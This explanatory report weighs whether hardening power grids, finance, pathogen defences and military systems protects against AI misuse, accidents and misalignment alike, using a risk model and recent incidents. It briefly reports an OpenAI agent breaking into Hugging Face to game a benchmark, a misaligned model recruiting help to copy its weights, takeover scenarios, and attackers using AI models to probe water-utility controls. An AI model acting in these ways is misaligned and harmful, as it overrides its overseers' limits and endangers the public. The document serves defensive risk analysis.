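# Hardening the Common Endpoints of AI Harm: Power Grids, Financial Systems, Pathogens and Military Systems

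## Misuse, accidents and misalignment, and where their damage lands

A terrorist could use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to plan an attack. A faulty system could send the wrong command to a power station, or a capable one could pursue a goal that nobody gave it. People who work on AI safety mostly sort these dangers by cause, since stopping a terrorist and correcting a faulty program are different jobs. Another way is to sort them by where the damage happens. In many of the scenarios in which AI harms millions of people, the harm comes through the same few routes: power grids, financial systems, the spread of pathogens and weapons.

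An *endpoint* is the system through which a harmful event does its large-scale damage. *Hardening* an endpoint means changing it so that fewer harmful events get through, or so that it fails less badly and recovers faster. Some people conclude that hardening would protect against misuse, accidents and misalignment all at once, even if no one knew which was the cause. Judging that idea requires understanding these causes, and the boundaries between them are unclear.

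### Three causes and three awkward cases

The *cause* of a harmful event is whatever starts it. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. An *accident* is harm that neither the people involved nor the AI system aimed at, and that results from error, malfunction or unforeseen interaction. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety, gives the example of an AI running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because the AI has no record that the line needs maintenance. In *misalignment*, an AI system pursues goals that its developer and user did not intend.

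Misalignment matters most for *AI agents*, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Given a task, an agent breaks it into steps, uses tools such as a web browser, checks the results and continues, with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity, so by this definition a system can be misaligned for years without hurting anyone. The misalignment causes harm only when the system acts on it.

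Suppose a firm sells control software for power plants, knowing that the software sometimes issues wrong commands. If this causes a blackout that nobody at the firm wanted, the blackout is an accident, because the definition depends on what people intended, not on what they knew. It would be misuse if the firm had sold the software in order to cause blackouts. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a similar real case, the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers did not intend the death, so it was an accident, but they were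 still to blame for it.

A harder case to classify is an AI agent that breaks into somebody's computer, unasked, to finish a harmless task for a user. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers a test based on the cause of the harm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) The harm counts as misalignment if its cause lay inside the system, in its training or internal workings, and as a mistake if the cause lay only in surroundings the system had no information about. An AI that jokes about death to a user, not knowing that the user is at a funeral, has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, an agent working from a wrong list of permitted machines has had an accident. If the system had the information that the machine was off limits and the agent went in anyway, the case is misalignment, even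 if the final goal was innocent. Not everyone would agree. When an OpenAI agent chasing a benchmark score broke into the AI-model hub Hugging Face in July 2026, the security researcher Alan Woodward rejected the word "rogue". In his view, reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the agent did what its makers asked, by cheating.

If a criminal copies a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, and uses the copy to plan an attack, this is misuse. The developer's poor security made the attack possible, but the criminal initiated it. Good alignment may not help, because a model that faithfully serves whoever runs it will also serve a thief. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) goes further, arguing that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though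 techniques that don't are possible in principle.

The theft of a model can involve both misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the developer's control. Google DeepMind does not present its categories as exclusive, and expects the usual measures against each to remain useful in mixed cases. Its definition of misuse is narrower than the one above because it covers only harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. It therefore excludes a developer that uses its own model to attack an enemy, which the definition above counts as misuse.

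### The quarrel over "accident versus misuse"

Several writers think that dividing harms into accidents and misuse is itself harmful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both words direct attention to the last step before the harm, which is the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. A longer history of incentives and competition, which they call *structure*, often leads up to that step. If one person or system had behaved differently, the danger would have dropped a good deal in a plain case of misuse or accident, but it would have stayed about the same in a structural case, because someone else under the same pressure would have done much the same thing. They compare structural cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow off.

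Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. AI that analyzes surveillance data well enough to track hidden missiles and submarines could put those weapons at risk, and even a state with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. This could start a war even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

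The widely discussed forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) argues that we should expect any technology whose harms fall on other people to be deployed negligently by default. It argues that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests someone who wanted to destroy the world, which almost nobody does.

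One commenter on the post pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown of an American reactor, had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar observation about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter doubted that "recklessness" would work better, because researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else. In the post's favour, someone noted that road-safety specialists have been dropping "accident" for the reason the post gives.

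Much of this disagreement is about connotation, and defining accidents by aim mostly resolves it, because an accident can still be grossly negligent. The point about structure still holds, since competition and haste make faulty releases, weak safeguards against theft and hurried testing of agents more likely, and so contribute indirectly to all three causes. But the nuclear example fits none of the three, because the war happened even though nobody misused anything, nothing malfunctioned and no system had the wrong goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* keeps "structural risks" as a separate area for harms of this kind, which nobody intends and which develop slowly enough that people could in principle have stepped in. Misuse, accident and misalignment therefore cover harms with a specific trigger, but not everything that could go wrong with AI.

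### From the laboratory to the damage

However an event begins, it has to pass through several stages before it harms many people. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a chain of five in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Someone *develops* an AI capability, it *diffuses* to users, and somebody *uses* it in a way that could do harm, on purpose or not. (A system outside anyone's control may have no user, so they suggest the broader word "operation".) An *initial harm* follows, and then a wider *impact*, measured, for example, in lives or money.

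They illustrate the chain with spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write them to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when a message works and the criminal gets access to sensitive files. If the company makes arms and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, the impact may be deaths in a later war.

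Society can intervene before each step. Measures that act before development or diffusion change what AI can do or who can get it, and Bernardi and colleagues call them capability-modifying. Everything later is *adaptation*, which takes the spread of AI as given and tries to reduce the harm that comes of it. They divide adaptation into three:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely, by making it harder or more costly. The company could keep its staff's names and contact details out of reach.
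- *Defence* assumes that the attempt happens and reduces its chance of doing the initial harm. Staff could learn to recognise suspicious messages, and only a handful of them might be able to open the most sensitive files.
- *Remedy* assumes that the initial harm has happened and limits what follows. One of their odder suggestions is that the company plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what it has bought.

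Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance rather than remedy because, although it comes after a crime, the threat of it can deter people beforehand. They compare the whole scheme to climate policy, where cutting emissions corresponds to capability modification and building for a hotter world corresponds to adaptation.

A *source control* is a measure on the AI system or its developer, such as alignment training, access limits or release rules. Source controls come at the top of the chain and hardening comes towards the bottom. The following example shows where each comes in a cyberattack on a power grid.

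| Step | In a cyberattack on a grid | What can be done before this step | Source control or hardening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that finds software flaws | Leave the capability out, or train the model to refuse harmful requests | Source control |
| Diffusion | Outsiders gain access to the model | Release it in stages; cut off customers who break the rules | Source control |
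| Use | Someone turns the model on a grid operator | Avoidance: detect intruders early; agree across borders to prosecute them | Early detection on the grid's own network is hardening; prosecution is neither |
| Initial harm | Equipment goes offline | Defence: find and repair flaws; share warnings between operators | Hardening |
| Impact | Hospitals and water supplies lose power | Remedy: backup generators; drills for restarting the grid; compensation | Hardening, except compensation |

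Hardening is therefore narrower than adaptation, which also includes measures that may be worth having but leave the grid itself unchanged, such as a treaty against cyberterrorism or a fund for victims. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between initial harm and impact is partly a matter of choice. This is more true of accidents, where there is no attacker's plan whose first success could mark the boundary.

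### Four endpoints

*Power grids* carry electricity from generators to users, and supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a line or generator fails, its load shifts to others. If those are overloaded, protective devices disconnect them too, and a local fault can become a regional blackout. Water pumps, hospitals, telephones, fuel stations and card payments run on electricity, and backup generators work only until their fuel runs out. A blackout of a few hours is mostly a nuisance, but one that lasted for weeks across a large region would endanger lives.

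Power grids run much of their equipment with *operational technology*, computers that control physical machinery such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. A bad command to one of these computers can cut off a town's power or wreck a machine that takes months to replace. Bernardi and colleagues note that state attackers have already disabled electricity grids in Ukrainian cities without using AI.

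*Financial systems* move wages and payments, make loans, and settle trades. They depend on confidence as well as computers. Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so a rumour can bring down a sound bank. A fund that has to sell quickly pushes down the price of assets that others hold. Households are harmed through unpaid wages, frozen accounts and lost jobs. Financial failures kill less directly than blackouts, but they can spread across borders within minutes.

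*Pathogens*, the viruses, bacteria and fungi that cause disease, are an unusual endpoint because nobody built or operates the system. They do damage by spreading through a population. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, cases multiply, and a release that first infected a few people can spread across a continent. COVID-19 spread this way and killed millions of people. A spreading pathogen cannot be shut down, so hardening means changing the conditions that let it spread, for instance through vaccines, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection.

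*Nuclear and other military systems* join sensors, communications, commanders and weapons, so that a state can detect an attack and answer it. Here the catastrophe may come from equipment that works perfectly. A missile launched on a false alarm or a forged order flies as well as any other, and a nuclear exchange could kill millions within hours. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which treats severe harm from AI mistakes alone as fairly implausible in general, names military use as one of two exceptions: the stakes are extreme, and rivalry may push states to deploy systems despite the risks. (The other is research in which an AI develops a dangerous technology without registering the danger.)

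An endpoint is easy to confuse with the *route* by which an event reaches it and with the event's *victims*. Suppose an intruder tricks an engineer with an email, moves from the office network to a grid's controllers and blacks out a city, and patients die in a hospital there. The email and the office network were the route, the grid was the endpoint, and the patients were among the victims. In the spear-phishing example, the arms company is a victim of the theft, but the large-scale damage comes later and elsewhere, through weapons. The same system can also change roles from one event to the next. A grid whose failure stops card payments is an endpoint for the people left in the dark and a route into the financial system.

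## The argument for hardening endpoints, in five premises

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contains the clearest statement of the argument for hardening. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects may be enormous but which people can control. They write that "the primary defense against misalignment, again, lies downstream", meaning in the systems that AI might damage. Society already needs hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity against people who misuse AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to work against AI systems with the wrong goals.

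Narayanan and Kapoor's case starts from misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a request often gives no sign of how the answer will be used. A criminal who wants to break into a company can ask a model to summarise an employee's public profiles and, separately, to write a persuasive email. An advertiser might ask for the same things. Only the criminal's own software combines the answers into an attack, so the plan never appears in the requests, and a model that refused every such request would be useless for honest work. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. These defences improved over decades against human attackers, and a filter can catch a suspicious message whether a person or a model wrote it.

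Narayanan and Kapoor extend the conclusion to misalignment in two sentences, but this reason for it doesn't carry over. A model that a criminal is exploiting lacks the context, whereas a misaligned agent may have all the context it needs and be making the plan itself. Their better argument is that before anyone lets an AI system make important decisions, it will have had to work reliably on less important ones, and a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail there. They treat the harder case, a system that behaves well only until it has power, as an engineering problem. This is reasonable for software that an organisation chooses to install. It is less reassuring about software that gets in uninvited, as the OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face in July 2026, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they recommend tighter security at places like Hugging Face.

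Narayanan and Kapoor give the companies that build and deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with safety regulation where market pressure is too weak. They expect those companies to keep their systems under control with methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Their policy proposals address accidents and attacks together through *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. (They also propose resilience as an alternative to restricting who can obtain powerful AI, which is a separate dispute.) They exclude military AI, so their claim doesn't cover nuclear weapons. They don't want developers to abandon alignment, which they credit with reducing harmful outputs and hindering casual wrongdoers.

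### Older versions of the idea

Emergency planners have worked on a similar principle for decades. *All-hazards planning* means preparing once for the tasks that many emergencies share, instead of writing a separate plan for each kind. *A Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), traces some of its material to the Federal Civil Defense Guide of the 1960s. The current edition, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), gives the example of floods, wildfires and releases of hazardous materials. They arrive at different speeds and affect different areas, but any of them may force a town to evacuate people and open shelters, and that work is much the same in each case.

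FEMA applies this to deliberate attacks too, calling terrorism "a motivation rather than a mode of attack". Fire and ambulance crews do essentially the same things after a deliberate chemical release as after an accidental spill. The few exceptions the guide lists are investigation, protection from secondary events such as a further attack, and *attribution* (finding out who or what caused an event and whether anyone intended it). Planners add annexes to the common plan for details that differ between hazards. The annex on long power outages is close to a plan for an endpoint, because it covers how a community copes without electricity for days or weeks rather than how to repair whatever went wrong.

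Academic researchers made the general case for this kind of planning. *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), from the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, criticises "agent specific" thinking, where the agent is a physical cause such as a hurricane or a radiation leak. It also challenges the usual distinction between acts of God and human-made disasters, and proposes that planners treat all disasters as social events.

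Quarantelli (1993), in *Disasters and Catastrophes*, discussed earthquakes and chemical spills together but set aside wars, riots, sabotage and terrorist attacks. He wrote that many conflicts last longer and spread wider than a typical disaster and, more importantly, that at least one party to a conflict means to do harm. So this early attempt to treat disasters alike covered accidents but left out the equivalent of AI misuse.

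Quarantelli also thought that plans for disasters would only partly work for what he called catastrophes, which strike most of a community at once. Hurricane Andrew damaged so many police, fire and medical buildings in southern Florida that the usual first responders could hardly operate. Emergency planning may therefore be a limited guide to preparing for AI catastrophes, because most of the experience behind it comes from smaller events.

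*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach to dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. It describes each catastrophe by the *critical system* that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. An asteroid strike becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid, its dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins harvests for long enough. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could cause famine in the same way. A method of producing food without sunlight would therefore help in all three cases, despite their unrelated causes. The paper also mentions the need for digital systems that are resilient to "error or malice".

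Avin and colleagues conclude from this only that alternative foods may deserve more attention than people first thought, and that countries may still want to invest in disarmament and asteroid deflection. A measure that helps against several risks doesn't automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter. They bring causes back into their scheme when they turn to prevention. A pandemic that starts because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases may spread just like one that starts with a laboratory leak, but preventing the two takes different work.

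In October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a plan to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on infrastructure whose disruption would do the most damage, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. Ranking infrastructure this way still focuses on endpoints. But CISA also wants intelligence about adversaries to guide its operations, which makes sense only if knowing the likely cause improves protection.

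### Five premises

Put step by step, the argument needs five premises:

1. *Convergence*: misuse, accidents and misalignment do most of their large-scale damage through the same few endpoints.
2. *Equal protection*: hardening those endpoints works equally well against each cause. Protection that meets this standard is *cause-independent*.
3. *No displacement*: the threat does not move to something unprotected. (*Displacement* is an attacker's move to another target or method after someone has hardened the first choice.)
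4. *Outside threat*: the threat comes from outside the protected system, and not from the people or software that run it.
5. *Response without diagnosis*: people can respond and recover without knowing the cause.

Convergence is a matter of degree. All three causes could lead to harm through power grids, for instance, but misuse might do so far more often than accidents. If so, which endpoint to harden would depend on which cause was more common.

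A recent American programme shows both the appeal of equal protection and its dependence on an outside threat. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes how CISA wants operators to prepare for cyberattacks. During an attack, an operator would disconnect its operational technology from suppliers, telecommunications networks and its own business systems, and keep essential services running in isolation. It would then restore the damaged systems using backups and procedures it had already prepared and tested. CISA says the same preparations can also help with natural disasters, communications outages and routine failures.

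That is good evidence that one measure can help against several causes, though not that it helps equally against each. Tested backups are useful after almost any failure, but isolation is useful only when the danger is on the other side of the connection. For example, if the harm comes from an AI system that runs the pumps from the operator's own controllers, disconnecting the business network leaves that system in charge.

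All-hazards planning offers the least guidance on displacement, because most of the hazards it covers cannot choose a target. Strengthening one town's roofs doesn't divert a hurricane to another town, but a criminal might respond to stronger defenses by choosing a different target, and so might a misaligned AI that could reach its goal by several routes.

The idea of responding without a diagnosis has the longest record, since towns have sheltered and fed people after emergencies of every kind. A *no-regret response* is an action worth taking whatever caused the event, such as opening a shelter. Narayanan and Kapoor use "no regret" differently, for policies that would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something much harder to control. A policy can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, safety tests for new AI models might be worth having however AI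 develops, yet do nothing for a town that has lost power. FEMA's exceptions suggest that the need for a diagnosis grows after the immediate rescue, when officials start to ask whether there will be another attack.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak one is that hardening lowers the risk from every cause. The strong one is that hardening can replace diagnosing and fixing the causes.

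The weak conclusion can hold even if the premises are only partly true. It requires that each cause does some of its damage through the hardened endpoint, that the protection stops some of the events each cause produces there, and that displacement does not cancel the gain. When these conditions are met, the conclusion holds even if the protection works much better against accidents than against misuse.

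The strong conclusion requires all five premises to be at least nearly true and the remaining risk to be small. Protection that stops four out of five catastrophes from each cause is perfectly cause-independent, but a fifth of the catastrophes still happen. Few people would accept that for nuclear war or a severe pandemic, so there would be good reason to work on the causes as well.

Avin and colleagues draw only the weak conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor go further by calling downstream defence "primary", but they don't draw the strong conclusion because they still see uses for alignment. The strong conclusion is still worth testing, because doing so would settle whether a government that can't tell which cause is most likely can harden its endpoints and stop worrying about the cause.

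### A simple model

A small model shows how much depends on equal protection. Let *c* stand for a cause and *e* for an endpoint. Then

risk = Σ over all *c* and *e* of λ(*c*) × *q*(*e*|*c*) × *h*(*c*,*e*)

Here λ(*c*) is the number of harmful events per year from cause *c*, and *q*(*e*|*c*) is the share of those events that reach endpoint *e*. The *pass-through probability*, *h*(*c*,*e*), is the chance that an event which reaches the endpoint gets past its protections and does catastrophic damage. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of catastrophes per year from one cause at one endpoint, and the sum adds these up. For simplicity, we assume that each event reaches at most one endpoint, and we count every catastrophe equally. Source controls mostly lower λ, while hardening lowers *h*, including by speeding up recovery so that a failure never becomes catastrophic.

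Take a single endpoint and suppose that *h* is the same for every cause. If *N* events from all causes together reach the endpoint each year, the risk is *h* × *N*. Hardening that lowers the pass-through probability from *h* to *h*′ brings the risk down to *h*′ × *N*. The proportional reduction is

(*hN* − *h*′*N*) / *hN* = 1 − *h*′/*h*

*N* and the mix of causes have cancelled out, so a planner could know exactly what fraction of the risk the hardening would remove without knowing whether misuse, accidents or misalignment were more common. The number of catastrophes prevented still depends on *N*, so even in this case the planner needs some idea of how often events happen to judge whether the hardening is worth its price.

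*h* can differ between causes, as long as hardening cuts it by the same proportion for each. If hardening cut *h* from 0.6 to 0.12 for misuse and from 0.2 to 0.04 for accidents, both values would fall by 80%, and so would the total.

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose 100 events reach an endpoint and *h* is 0.5 for every cause, so 50 become catastrophes. If hardening lowers *h* to 0.1 for every cause, 10 catastrophes remain, a fall of 80% whatever the mix of causes. Now suppose hardening works less well against misalignment and lowers *h* only to 0.4, perhaps because the AI system is already inside the endpoint.

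| Events by cause (misuse / accident / misalignment) | Catastrophes before hardening | After, with equal protection | After, with weaker protection against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 | 10 (down 80%) | 16 (down 68%) |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 50 | 10 (down 80%) | 28 (down 44%) |

In the 50/30/20 case, the 80 misuse events and accidents lead to 8 catastrophes (80 × 0.1), and the 20 misalignment events lead to 8 more (20 × 0.4). In the 20/20/60 case, the corresponding figures are 4 and 24. Each increase of ten percentage points in misalignment's share of events lowers the risk reduction by six percentage points. The weak conclusion holds for any mix, since the risk would fall by 20% even if every event came from misalignment. But a planner who didn't know the mix could say only that the hardening would remove between 20% and 80% of the risk.

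This uncertainty can change what the planner should buy. Suppose the same money could instead buy hardening that lowers *h* from 0.5 to 0.2 for every cause, removing 60% of the risk. The original hardening is the better purchase if misalignment accounts for less than a third of the events, and the alternative is better if it accounts for more. The planner therefore needs at least a rough diagnosis of the causes to choose well.

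Hardening also changes which cause matters most. In the 50/30/20 case, misalignment accounts for a fifth of the events but half of the catastrophes that remain after hardening. As protection against the other causes improves, the cause it handles worst makes up a larger share of the remaining damage.

The mix of causes can matter even when protection is equal, if different causes tend to reach different endpoints. Suppose *h* is 0.5 at both a power grid and a payment system. Four-fifths of misuse events reach the grid and the rest reach the payment system, and these shares are reversed for accidents. Hardening the grid alone, from 0.5 to 0.1, would remove 64% of the total risk if every event were misuse, but only 16% if every event were an accident. The mix no longer matters if the planner can harden both endpoints to the same degree.

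So far *q* has stayed fixed while *h* fell, as the no-displacement premise requires. If half of the 50 misuse events in the 50/30/20 case with equal protection instead move to an unhardened endpoint where *h* is still 0.5, there are 20 catastrophes in total rather than 10, and the risk falls by 60% rather than 80%. If all 50 moved to a target where every attempt succeeded, there would be 55 catastrophes, more than before the hardening, and even the weak conclusion would fail. That case is extreme, because attackers who knew of such an easy target would probably have gone there first.

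## Whether different causes reach the same endpoints

The convergence premise is a claim about *q*, the share of each cause's harmful events that reaches each endpoint. Nobody has measured *q* for catastrophes, because AI hasn't yet caused one. In place of measurements, there are researchers' lists of how a catastrophe might happen and a growing number of smaller incidents at water plants, airlines and hospitals.

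### Four lists of routes to catastrophe

In 2025 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

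The RAND researchers expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. They couldn't rule out extinction by pathogen, although a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis, because some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and can last for centuries. But the researchers found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

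The team thought that to succeed by any of these routes, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems involved, win people's help while hiding its actions, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead. They concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. So for harm of this size, at most two causes, misuse and misalignment, can reach the same endpoints.

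Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the gases and watching more closely for pandemics, because these steps would lower the risk of extinction "whether from AI or some other cause". This applies the argument for hardening endpoints to human extinction. He draws only the weak conclusion, since he also wants investment in AI safety research.

Critics reply that an AI already in control wouldn't need any of RAND's routes. Conquerors seldom have to kill everybody. The Dutch army, for example, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, out of a national population of about nine million. An AI that had gained power over a society could destroy it later, slowly, by whatever means were convenient. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the RAND study, because losing control takes much less than killing everyone.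 Whether it weakens the convergence premise depends on how the AI gains control. Hardening the endpoints could still stop an AI that threatens people with a pathogen or seizes weapons, but guarding laboratories and missile silos would make little difference if it persuades and pays people instead.

RAND chose its three routes because people commonly regard them as existential threats, so its study can't rule out others. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) instead lists interference with transport, failures of energy systems, new pathogens and military escalation. Three of these match the four endpoints in this report, but the list has transport instead of finance. The paper offers these classes only as examples and draws on earlier writing about AI risk, so some of the agreement between lists may come from researchers reading the same papers.

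Carpenter and colleagues mainly warn about lists in general. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that "God alone knows". They use the term "Lucretius problem" for people's tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. As a remedy, they propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta. Many rounds of this might reveal that the scenarios keep ending in the same few systems, but they would cover only scenarios that somebody had thought of.

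*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closer to testing convergence by tracing six risks step by step from source to harm. In the biological example, a malicious person uses a design tool to help make and release a pathogen. In the sudden takeover example, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. Misuse and misalignment therefore reach the same endpoint. However, the takeover pathway comes from a work of fiction, and Chin notes that people who argue for this risk typically don't spell out the physical steps. Chin also classes biological, chemical and nuclear risks and cyberattacks as intentional, so there is no accidental pathway to compare. Because the paper gives only one scenario for each risk and no probabilities, it can show that two causes might share an endpoint, but not how often they would.

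The broadest evidence is a survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the *Delphi* method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each of 24 risks, and considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable across most of the risks.

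This gives some support to treating finance and military systems as endpoints, but little guidance on pathogens, because a pathogen isn't a sector of the economy. A sector can also be vulnerable to a risk without being where the damage spreads from. For example, the experts rated the information sector as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, but leaked records don't normally start a catastrophe.

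| Endpoint | RAND study | Carpenter and colleagues | Chin | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | No | Yes | Only as part of critical infrastructure | Not among the three most vulnerable sectors |
| Financial systems | No | No | No separate pathway | Among the three most vulnerable sectors |
| Pathogens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a wider risk, weapons and cyberattacks |
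| Nuclear and other military systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, through weapons or war | National security among the three most vulnerable sectors |
| Examples outside the four | Geoengineering | Transport | Loss of human autonomy, environmental harm | Information sector, concentration of power |

Pathogens and weapons appear in every column, but power grids and finance appear only where the researchers counted harms short of extinction, so fewer endpoints could produce the worst outcomes.

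### What attackers and accidents have reached so far

*Programmable logic controllers* are a common kind of operational technology. Water plants, factories and power stations use them, and some owners leave them reachable from the internet. They became a frequent target of attacks in 2026.

*Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a campaign US agencies link to Iran disrupted controllers in several sectors of American infrastructure, which interrupted operations and cost the affected organisations money. Then, on 26 and 27 July, somebody attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. According to *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (The Hacker News, 2026), the town of Braham temporarily lost its water plant and asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had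 trouble communicating with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and its staff ran the system by hand. By 28 July the state knew of no town still asking people to change how they used drinking water. *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (CBS News, 2026) reported that investigators were looking into whether Iran was responsible, but officials had not named an attacker.

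These were deliberate attacks, but AI doesn't appear in the published accounts of them. They are evidence about AI misuse only because an attacker using AI might well choose the same machines.

In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write software for breaking into a common family of controllers at energy, water, chemical and food plants, among others. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that the activity was mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. The agencies mention damaged equipment, safety incidents and failures cascading between systems only as possibilities.

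An intruder got further into one organisation, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports an analysis of the break-in by the security firm Dragos. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore the utility's office network, then tried to cross into the systems that run the water supply. Dragos found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. The models sped up known methods but did not invent a new way of attacking industrial equipment.

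In Monterrey, Dragos found that Claude had independently identified a system connected to the water controls as a potentially critical target. A misaligned agent looking for leverage could also use that knowledge. This is only a hint of what such an agent might do, since Claude was working for somebody who wanted to find targets.

The most familiar recent accident, which didn't involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update crashed Windows computers and kept them from restarting normally, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and some banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

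An attacker who controlled CrowdStrike's updates could have caused much the same disruption as the faulty update of July 2024, and hospitals would have needed the same paper forms to get through it. Misuse and accidents can therefore have overlapping effects, but their endpoints overlap less. The faulty update crashed office computers and servers, whereas the attackers of 2026 targeted the machines that run pumps. Taking those machines off the internet is a sensible defence against intruders, but it wouldn't have kept an airline's check-in desks working during the CrowdStrike outage.

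Misalignment has caused no comparable incident at any of the four endpoints. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which is a software company, not a power grid or a weapons system.

Each cause may also favour different endpoints. A terrorist can black out a region without needing its electricity, but a misaligned AI that wanted to keep running would usually do better to take control of a working grid than to wreck it. A pandemic could also cut off what AI needs to run. The RAND researchers, as quoted by The Sociable, say the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died. Accidents happen mostly where people have already put software in charge, so they are more likely in a grid control room than in the design of a pathogen.

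### Harms that bypass the four endpoints

Some routes to catastrophe don't require any of the four endpoints. In *gradual disempowerment*, people slowly lose influence over the economy and government as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. In Chin's version, useful AI spreads through the economy, employers replace workers with it, and people can no longer afford the basics. This can happen without misuse or the failure of any single system, while the power grid and banks keep running. Chin thinks most of the protection would have to come late in the process, by managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs. These measures are a form of adaptation, but they don't harden a grid or a payment system.

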